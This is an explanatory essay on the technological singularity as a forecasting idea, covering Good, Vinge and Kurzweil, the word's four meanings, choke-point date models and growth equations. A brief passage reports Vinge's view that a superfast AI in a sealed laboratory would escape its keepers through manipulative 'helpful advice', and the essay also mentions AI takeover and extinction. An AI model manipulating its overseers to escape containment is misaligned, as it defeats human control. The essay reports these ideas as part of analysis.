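# The technological singularity as a forecasting idea, and why many forecasters avoid the word

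## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is an expected turning point in technology, after which change would be so fast or so deep that the past would be a poor guide to the future. Most people who expect one think that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. Some people expect it decades from now, others think it will never happen, and in 2026 several heads of AI companies declared that it had already begun.

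Forecasters care about the idea because it affects when they expect future inventions to arrive. If AI learns to do the work of human researchers, and research then speeds up greatly, a large share of the century's inventions might follow within a few years. Many forecasters who believe something like this still avoid the word "singularity" because it has at least four meanings: growth that reaches infinity, a runaway loop in which machines improve machines, a point beyond which prediction fails, and many changes happening in a short time. People easily confuse these meanings, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

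### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 1 when x is 1, 10 when x is 0.1, and 1,000 when x is 0.001. The result grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and at zero it is undefined. If x is the number of years left before some date, the formula describes a quantity that passes every limit before that date arrives. With ordinary compound growth, a quantity that doubles every year is enormous after a century but still finite.

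Physicists took up the word for the centre of a black hole. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes that centre as a collapsed star with apparently zero volume and infinite density. A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface of finite size where the forces are finite. Light cannot escape from inside the horizon, so an observer outside cannot see past it. Writers on technology have borrowed two quite different ideas from black holes, the infinity at the centre and the limit on what an outside observer can see.

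The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and electronic computing, about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading toward "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on.

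Ulam wrote this one-sentence paraphrase after von Neumann's death. It gives no mechanism or date and doesn't mention thinking machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than 1/x does near zero, but it is unclear whether Ulam meant it that way. Kurzweil later read the remark as an observation that progress is exponential, but Ulam reported only that progress was "ever accelerating".

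### Good's machine that designs machines

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, though he was not the first to suggest something similar. According to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and Good had described the core of his own idea by 1959. The version usually quoted is from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

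I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

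He was wrong about the date, though this does not affect the argument. But the argument needs a condition that the famous passage leaves out. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third 5 per cent more than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent more than the third, and so on. The machines would keep improving for ever without becoming more than 22 per cent more intelligent than the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, supplied the condition in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007). He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, saying that each improvement has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

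Discussions of Good's argument now use several terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, although some economists reserve the term for growth to infinity in finite time. Forethought's recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need better software, chip technology and chip production.

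Definitions vary. *The Singularity*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, analyzes Good's argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument needs three premises: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, barring disasters, deliberate prevention or lack of interest.

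His lowest level is well below AGI as defined above. The average human cannot design a processor, so a machine of average ability could not run Good's loop on its own. AGI could at least start the loop, because the work people do includes AI research.

All of this assumes that a mouse, a person and a machine can be ranked on one scale of intelligence, an assumption Chalmers acknowledged making for the sake of argument. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted a measure of intelligence that does not use the human mind as the standard. It is based on how efficiently a system uses resources to steer the world toward its own preferences across many domains.

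### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's slope

Good wrote of an "explosion", but Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, attached the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. He wrote about it in an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling" at the idea. He explained it more fully ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

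In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that such intelligence would speed up progress, much as human thought already had. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and a greater mind would be faster still. He thought developments that people had put "a million years" off would probably arrive within the next century.

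Vinge gave a date because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid setting another deadline that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and four years of it remain at the end of 2026. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

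Vinge credited von Neumann with the word but thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and the reason for its name. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he explained that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet he wrote a good deal about life after that point in his 1993 paper, including human extinction and the possible uses of human-like minds as components of larger ones. He also separated "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years without ever arriving at a human insight. His claim that the future is unknowable is most plausible for strong superhumanity.

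Kurzweil moved the idea a long way from this. His Singularity is a future period, not a point, in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it permanently transforms human life. People merge with their machines instead of being left behind by them. Growth rates stay finite throughout, though growth looks vertical to anyone who has not been enhanced. A year later, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told the writer Kevin Kelly that he had never meant a point of infinity. He was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and he thought it difficult but not impossible to say something about what lies beyond it. He agreed with Kelly that the Singularity is not a discrete event.

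If "singularity" implies neither infinite growth nor a completely unpredictable future, it mostly means very fast technical progress. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil derived his date for the singularity, 2045, from a smooth curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation in his book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, and that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy that much computing. He expected the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers, enough for a billion such machines. Each year's new hardware would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, a change he judged profound enough to call the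 singularity.

The last step is the weak one. On the same projections, a year's new hardware would match all of humanity in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billion times as much would disrupt the world but that amount would not. The date makes more sense as the latest time by which something disruptive would happen than as an estimate of when it will. The calculation also counts only hardware, so Kurzweil needed a separate argument, based on progress in brain scanning, that the software would be ready in time.

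Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, has changed less than the description of what it marks. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he again associated 2045 with a billionfold rise in the intelligence of the whole human and machine civilisation. The publicity for a later book of his associates the same year with a millionfold enhancement through a direct link between brains and AI.

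Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045 refer to somewhat different events. Vinge's date was for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil expected machines to match humans by the end of the 2020s, which is close to Vinge's window, and used "singularity" for something he expected about fifteen years later.

### Four meanings under one word

By 2007 the confusion was bad enough that Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". In his essay, he divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong one. Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, a strict sense and a core sense between the two, which he used. The two classifications divide the meanings differently, and covering everything in both takes four meanings.

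| Meaning of "singularity" | Sense in Chalmers | School in Yudkowsky | Early source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches infinity at a definite date | Strict | None | The mathematical term |
| Machines improve machines in a runaway loop | Core | Intelligence Explosion | Good |
| Prediction fails beyond some point | Loose, in part | Event Horizon | Vinge |
| Many changes crowd into a short time | Loose, in part | Accelerating Change, roughly | Ulam, Kurzweil |

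The first row has no school because the enthusiasts Yudkowsky described did not need an infinity. Chalmers showed how one could arise in theory. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the computers now do this work themselves. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed within four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence also grows beyond any limit by the end of the fourth year. Chalmers added that physics forbids this, but he thought the process might still go far beyond human capacity before reaching physical limits. His core sense of the term therefore requires Good's loop but not an infinity.

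In the third row, the strong claim is that nobody can predict the actions of a mind greater than their own. Yudkowsky illustrated it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with great confidence, that it will win. A forecaster who uses "singularity" in this sense should therefore specify what cannot be predicted.

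The last row fits only roughly. The Accelerating Change school holds that technology speeds up its own progress, so the coming years will bring more change than the recent past did. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. But a smooth exponential has no special moment, and crowding requires one, or at least a stretch of years in which an unusual number of things happen together.

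Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but that their strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by predicting what superhuman minds will do, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim by assuming that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take over.

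### Why one meaning does not imply another

The four meanings are logically independent. One coherent story for each is enough to show this, even if the stories are unlikely.

A measure can grow to infinity while very little else changes. Suppose a country moves its road freight to self-driving lorries on a fixed plan that cuts the hours of human driving by the same amount every year until none remain, while total freight stays the same. Freight per hour of human driving then rises in proportion to 1/x, where x is the time left until the last driver retires, and on that day it has no finite value. Yet human engineers designed the lorries, anyone can read the plan, and the roads look much as they did before. Measures of productivity do behave like this when machines replace the last of the workers, and the infinity comes entirely from the denominator, the hours of human work, falling to zero.

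Suppose machines in a sealed laboratory redesign themselves into superintelligence within a year and stop at the limits of physics. The governments that own the laboratory release one of its inventions every ten years, from a list they published beforehand. Good's loop is complete, yet nothing has become infinite, changes reach the world slowly, and people outside can forecast their own lives fairly well. Vinge would have objected that no laboratory could contain such machines, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would come up with helpful advice that also set it free. He may well be right, but the story only needs to be logically consistent, not plausible.

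The biological route on Vinge's list could lead to a failure of prediction alone. Over several generations, doctors might raise human intelligence far above today's best and then find no way to raise it further. If these new people cared little for technology, their economy might grow at 2 per cent a year, with inventions coming at about the present pace and no machine improving itself. Yet we may be no more able to predict what they would value and how they would choose to live than a chimpanzee is to predict our politics.

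Technological advances can crowd into a few years without any superhuman mind. For example, a very cheap source of energy could lead companies to build, within ten years, the desalination plants, synthetic-fuel works and indoor farms that engineers had designed decades earlier but nobody could afford to run. People would have done all the designing, output would rise by a large but finite amount, and the trade press would foresee most of it from the old blueprints. A historian might reasonably call that decade a singularity, but Vinge would not have. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

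## How can one event pull many forecasts together?

In the cheap-energy example, the desalination plants, synthetic-fuel works and indoor farms all needed energy to become cheap first. An event like this is a choke point because the dates of many later developments depend on it. Vinge's claim that developments expected to be "a million years" away would probably come within a century has the same structure, with greater-than-human intelligence in place of cheap energy.

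Suppose someone thinks a cure for ageing is a thousand years away. That estimate combines a guess about how much research the cure still needs with a guess about how much research people do each year. Both guesses might be right, and the cure might still come this century if AI learns to do research and does a thousand times as much of it per year as people do. The date of the cure would then depend mostly on when that AI arrived. The same goes for new weapons, better robots and factories in space, to the extent that a shortage of research is holding them up.

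The AI can only bring forward developments that people would not have finished before it arrives. If human researchers are going to finish a vaccine in 2029 and the AI arrives in 2035, the vaccine's date stays the same. But the AI could bring forward a development that people alone would finish in 2200, because most forecasts for the AI are much earlier than that. Forecasts of distant developments therefore depend more on AI than forecasts of near ones.

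### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

They compare the growth of human research effort with that of AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

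Growth this fast makes a trend resemble an event. Suppose AI contributes 1 per cent as much research as people do. A year later it would contribute 25 per cent as much, and a year after that more than six times as much as human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to match human researchers' total contribution within two decades.

But more research does not bring proportionally more progress. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and people working on the same problem duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs about a 600-fold rise in total research effort, or nearly one doubling a year. Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing fivefold a year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold over the decade. By their formula, this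 would bring more than 300 years of progress. The scenario leaves out any runaway feedback loop in software, so the conclusion does not rest on Good's argument.

This argument assumes that thinking can substitute well for the other things research needs, such as experiments, laboratory equipment and patients for drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much more thinking would produce much better experiments, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that people could move from thinking to running the rest. To allow for the limits that remain, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. But this allowance is an assumption. If a field needs a fixed amount of laboratory work for each discovery, extra thinking won't make up for a shortage of laboratories.

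They also point out that overall progress is an average over fields, so a century's worth could come in a decade even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This is a fair defence of the average, but it is little help to anyone forecasting a cure, because that decade could contain a century of progress in mathematics and computer science and no new drugs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be very uneven. Fields that rely on reasoning or simulation would gain most, and those that need slow or expensive experiments would gain least. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill gave the example of studying how diet early in life affects life expectancy. An ideal trial would take about 70 years, and cleverer researchers could not shorten it because the participants would still have to age. He also said that superforecasters, people with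 unusually good records at prediction, do not share many of his views because they tend to expect broad trends to continue.

Human decisions would speed up least. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and a Cuban missile crisis that lasts 31 hours. Nobody would notice if everything sped up equally, but if only technology sped up, people would have as little time to make decisions as if they had lived through that century awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

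Some developments, such as space industry, would also have to wait for others. Controlling a robot is largely a problem of AI, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research AI to produce capable robots. Those robots could then build factories and more robots, and the much larger industry that resulted could put solar farms in space.

### The compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a milder version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The five to ten years would start with the arrival of "powerful AI", which he summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He set aside the question of when that would arrive, saying only that it might be as early as 2026 or might take much longer.

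Amodei, who had worked as a biologist, estimated that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei took this as a sign that a shortage of talent limits progress, and guessed that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

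He was "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent if some of the delay is fixed. Researchers have to wait for cells to grow and animals to age, and they need the results of one round of experiments before designing the next. A few rounds take years, no matter how many experiments run in parallel. On this view, AI could greatly increase the number of advances that follow the choke point, but the first ones would still take some time.

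Amodei rejected both the idea that AI would transform the world in seconds or days, which he took "the Singularity" to mean, and the idea that great intelligence would add very little. His forecast is milder than a century of progress in a decade mainly because it focuses on one group of sciences. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that their own figure "may well be an understatement".

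Amodei, though, expected faster progress in medicine than MacAskill and Moorhouse, who put drug development among the slow fields. He argued that clinical trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit requires a huge trial. A drug with a large effect needs less testing, and regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. A large effect would not speed up trials of drugs against ageing, whose full effects take decades to appear, unless researchers found a reliable early sign that the drugs work.

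### The date and the gap

A simple model shows how a choke point connects forecasts:

date of a development = date of the choke point + gap

The gap is the time between the choke-point event and a later development. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the date of the choke point has a standard deviation of 10 years, and each gap has a standard deviation of 3 years. For a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose also that the gaps are independent of each other and of the choke point's date.

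When independent uncertainties add, so do their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. Each later date therefore has a variance of 10² + 3² = 109. Any two of these dates share only the choke point, which contributes 100 of that variance, so their correlation is 100/109, or about 0.92. Unrelated dates would have a correlation of 0, and dates that moved together exactly would have a correlation of 1. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 years instead, each date has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500, and the correlation falls to 100/500, or 0.2.

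The table works out both cases for two developments with the same average gap.

| | Gaps uncertain by 3 years | Gaps uncertain by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two dates | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of each date | 10.4 years | 22.4 years |
| Standard deviation of each date once the choke point has happened | 3 years | 20 years |
| Chance that the two come within five years of each other | 76% | 14% |

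In the first case, the dates cluster tightly, although nobody knows when the cluster will come. If developments follow the choke point by six years on average, most might arrive between 2033 and 2039 if it comes in 2030, or between 2053 and 2059 if it comes in 2050. The forecaster can be fairly confident that a new weapon and a defence against it will appear within a few years of each other, but have little idea in which decade.

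A standard deviation of 10 years for the choke point is not unusually large. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026) gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. A bell curve with its middle half spanning those 18 years, from 2027 to 2045, would have a standard deviation of about 13 years.

The correlation between the dates of two developments depends on how uncertain the gaps are, not on how long they are, so highly correlated developments can still be far apart. If a cure comes 5 years after the AI, give or take 3, and a city on Mars comes 45 years after it, give or take 3, the two dates correlate at 0.92 but are about 40 years apart. Many changes will come in a short time only if the gaps are similar in length as well as fairly certain.

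The correlation also depends on what the forecaster knows. Once the forecaster knows the date of the choke point to within a year, the correlation in the first case drops to 1/10, though the developments are as close together as before.

The gaps are probably not independent. A strict regulator could delay cures, robots and new power plants all at once, and so could a shortage of computer chips. If gaps with a standard deviation of 20 years correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the dates rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The shared obstacle then acts as another choke point. Alexander notes that the gap before an AI could advance technology by a century in a year might depend on the gap before AI is doing half of knowledge-work jobs. Each round of invention may have to spread into use before people can learn enough from it to start the next.

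The gaps between the choke point and later developments can also depend on when the choke point comes. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, AI that matches human researchers soon still has plenty of room to grow, but it improves more slowly if it matches them only after training runs have hit the limits of the power supply. A delay in the choke point would then delay later developments by even more. But people would spend the extra years building laboratories and robots, which would shorten some of the gaps.

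### Forecasting one number

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* introduced four posts that condensed a long series of technical reports. Nearly all of that work tried to estimate a single date, the year when someone would develop transformative AI. Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect on the world, and Karnofsky had in mind AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had produced many of the reports.

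Even for forecasters interested mainly in what follows the choke point, it makes sense to concentrate on dating the choke point itself if the gaps after it are short and fairly certain. When each gap has a standard deviation of 3 years, halving the uncertainty about the choke point reduces the standard deviation of every later date from 10.4 years to 5.8. Halving the uncertainty about a single gap affects only one date, and reduces its standard deviation only to 10.1. When each gap has a standard deviation of 20 years, studying the gap helps more for any one development. Halving the uncertainty about the choke point then reduces the standard deviation of that development's date from 22.4 years to 20.6, while halving the uncertainty about the gap reduces it to 14.1. Someone who expects regulation and construction to take unpredictable decades should therefore study those rather than the arrival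 of AI.

Karnofsky then gave conditional forecasts. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it came, he saw at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50 per cent chance that whatever replaced them would be able to create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplied together, these give at least a one-in-six chance of all three. A critic can dispute one of these estimates and accept the others, which is hard to do with a single overall figure.

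Separate calendar dates don't show these connections. A forecaster who gives 2040 for a cure and 2042 for a new weapon, each with a wide range, hasn't said whether a late cure would mean a late weapon. A reader who assumed the dates were independent would put the chance of the two arriving within five years of each other at about a quarter, instead of the 76 per cent in the table. Forecasting the gaps between events provides this information and makes updating easier. The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts for its AI milestones and for the pace of progress after them. In early 2026, one of its forecasters moved his central date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone using his date with their own gaps could shift every later date earlier by the same amount without changing the gaps.

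Other forecasters have asked similar questions about the period after advanced AI arrives. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveys going back to 2016 had asked AI researchers how likely explosive progress was within 2 years and within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence, and the typical answers had not changed. *Five Years After AGI* (2024), on the forecasting website Metaculus, is a set of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters are to assume that AGI does not cause human extinction.

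However, nobody can check a gap until the choke point has happened. Vinge named dates so that his deadline could not keep moving, but a forecaster who gives only gaps sets no deadline. To be testable, the forecast also needs a date for the choke point.

### When does the clock start?

Adding a gap to a date only works if both refer to the same event, and forecasters have chosen quite different ones.

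| Forecaster | Event that starts the clock |
|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI systems together match the research effort of all human researchers |
| Amodei | "Powerful AI", the country of geniuses |
| Karnofsky | AI can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology |
| Alexander | AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs |
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work |

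These events might come years apart. For example, the AI Futures Project's event, when the company no longer needs its engineers, might come four years before Karnofsky's. A cure five years after Karnofsky's event would then come nine years after the AI Futures Project's. Someone who added Karnofsky's five-year gap to the AI Futures Project's date would expect the cure four years too soon.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI is an event worth dating. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which had an unmistakable first explosion and immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has no clear threshold, and that crossing one would not change the world at once, because the effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. When OpenAI released its model o3 in 2025, some prominent commentators called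 it a kind of AGI, while others saw at best a marginal improvement.

One paper divides definitions of AGI into three kinds and finds a flaw in each. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe understanding. Definitions based on test scores reward developers for passing the tests, whether or not the system is useful. Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the world as much as the AI, so people can apply them only after those effects occur.

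The last flaw matters most for choke points. Karnofsky's event is close to what the idea requires, but its definition partly assumes the result. If nobody can be sure that an AI can speed up science until science has sped up, the gap between the AI and the speed-up is short by definition, and the real uncertainty is about when the event will happen. The AI Futures Project's event is much easier to recognise, since a company knows whether it could do without its engineers. But it concerns software, and a company could reach it years before AI could run a biology laboratory.

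That example suggests there may be no single choke point. AI might be able to do mathematics years before chemistry, and chemistry years before clinical medicine. Each science would then have its own choke point, and its discoveries would cluster around the date when AI passed it. The sciences would still move together somewhat, since they draw on the same advances in AI, but less closely than the simple model implies.

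### Changes that come before the event

Some large changes might come before AI can automate research, contrary to the usual expectation that research automation comes first. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this case. It estimates that research and development spending accounts for only about 20 per cent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from more and better equipment, better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more money in automating ordinary work.

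Epoch AI also argues that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. It examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, including one of the five most important. The others needed skills such as handling samples, using equipment and directing long projects. An AI with all these skills could already do most other jobs, so on this view society goes through several waves of automation, with many people losing their work, before AI takes over research and any explosion of technology begins.

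Classifying tasks is a matter of judgement, and Epoch AI used labels from GPT-4.5, a language model released in 2025, for a wider comparison across 12 research occupations. The argument is also about fully automating research. AI that takes over half the tasks could still speed up the people who do the other half, especially in fields without laboratory work.

Inventions that add little to economic growth can still be very important. A new pathogen or a cure for a rare disease might add almost nothing to national income yet depend entirely on research. Epoch AI's figures therefore give more reason to doubt that changes in jobs and growth will come only after AI can do research than to doubt the same of new cures and weapons.

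In the model, a change that comes before the choke point has a negative gap. If half of office jobs disappear three years before AI can do research, the gap is minus three years. The two dates may still correlate strongly because both depend on the same improvements in AI. But the job losses do not depend on AI being able to do research, so delaying that ability would not necessarily prevent them. Forecasters therefore cannot identify the choke point from correlated dates alone.

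Asking only about the years after an event can hide changes that came before it. Metaculus has a question on what share of Americans will be in work five years after AGI. If most of the job losses came in the five years before AGI, a correct answer would show that employment was low but not when it fell. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that people are likely to feel the transformative effects of AI long before it resembles a human in every respect. Forecasters can guard against this problem by asking about the years both before and after the event.

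### Can anyone predict what comes afterwards?

Forecasters who use the choke-point idea predict that many developments will follow within ten years of research AI. This is nearly the opposite of claiming that nobody can see past the singularity. Someone who had no idea what would follow would be extremely uncertain about the gap between research AI and each later development. With a standard deviation of 50 years for each gap, the correlation between two dates falls to 0.04, and there is no longer any reason to expect the dates to cluster.

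Vinge made both kinds of claim in the same paper, forecasting rapid developments and writing that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from 13 people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and opened the idea to debate on a mailing list. During that debate, Hanson (1998) reported in *Singularity* that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Nine days later, in another message titled *Singularity*, Vinge restated his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

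That weaker claim is compatible with a choke point, because people can sometimes predict how much will change without understanding the changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technology they would expect by 2125 arriving within ten years. Amodei likewise asks what people could achieve unaided in the next hundred years. Most readers would get the specifics badly wrong. In 1925, hardly anyone could have predicted the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure. But anyone who knew that a century's worth of discoveries would arrive by 1935 could have predicted that governments would struggle to keep up.

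## Does accelerating progress have to head for infinity?

Progress can speed up forever without becoming infinite on any date. Many models of self-improving AI do reach infinity, because they use a simple equation that gives this result whenever one number in it is greater than 1.

### The standard equation

Let A be some measure of AI capability. The usual model makes the speed of progress depend on the capability already reached:

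rate of improvement of A = k × Aʳ

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability affects further progress. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so the percentage falls as A rises. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, so the percentage keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic. The doubling time then shrinks so fast that A passes every finite level before a definite date.

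Suppose A starts at 1, k is 0.1 a year and r is 1.5. Growth begins at 10 per cent a year, and after t years

A = 1 / (1 − t/20)²

At year 20 the bottom of the fraction is zero, so the formula has a mathematical singularity there. The first four doublings take about 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 20 years. Steady growth of 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, would multiply A by only 7.4 over the same 20 years, an increase the accelerating curve reaches in under 13.

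The outcome depends heavily on r. In the table, A always starts at 1 and k is always 0.1.

| Exponent r | A after 5 years | A after 20 years | Year in which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 4 | Never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 7.4 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | Infinite | 20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | – | 10 |

After five years, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 are almost indistinguishable, though only the curve for r = 1.1 ever reaches infinity. For any r above 1, the time left before it does is 1 / ((r − 1) × the current growth rate). When r is close to 1, a small error in measuring it can move the predicted date by decades.

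An exponent above 1 can come from fairly ordinary assumptions. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) explains how economists derive one from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas get harder to find. They let A measure how efficiently AI software uses a fixed stock of chips, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose doubling the researchers raises research output by 74 per cent, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, so each unit of output adds 19 per cent less to the growth rate. The growth rate still rises by 41 per cent with every doubling of A, which corresponds to an r of 1.5. Whether the real loop is this strong is an empirical question.

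In this model, the AI researchers increase in number but don't get smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. Anders Sandberg noticed the same gap 17 years earlier in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), and thought it might be the hardest problem in the field.

### Why milestones bunch together

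Suppose each doubling of A makes one more major invention possible. With steady 10 per cent growth, an invention arrives every 6.9 years. On the curve that reaches infinity in year 20, four arrive in the first 15 years and six more in the next four and a half. Milestones spaced evenly by capability therefore bunch together in time on this curve, even though nothing special happens in any particular year. A choke point also makes dates cluster, but it does so because many inventions wait for the same event.

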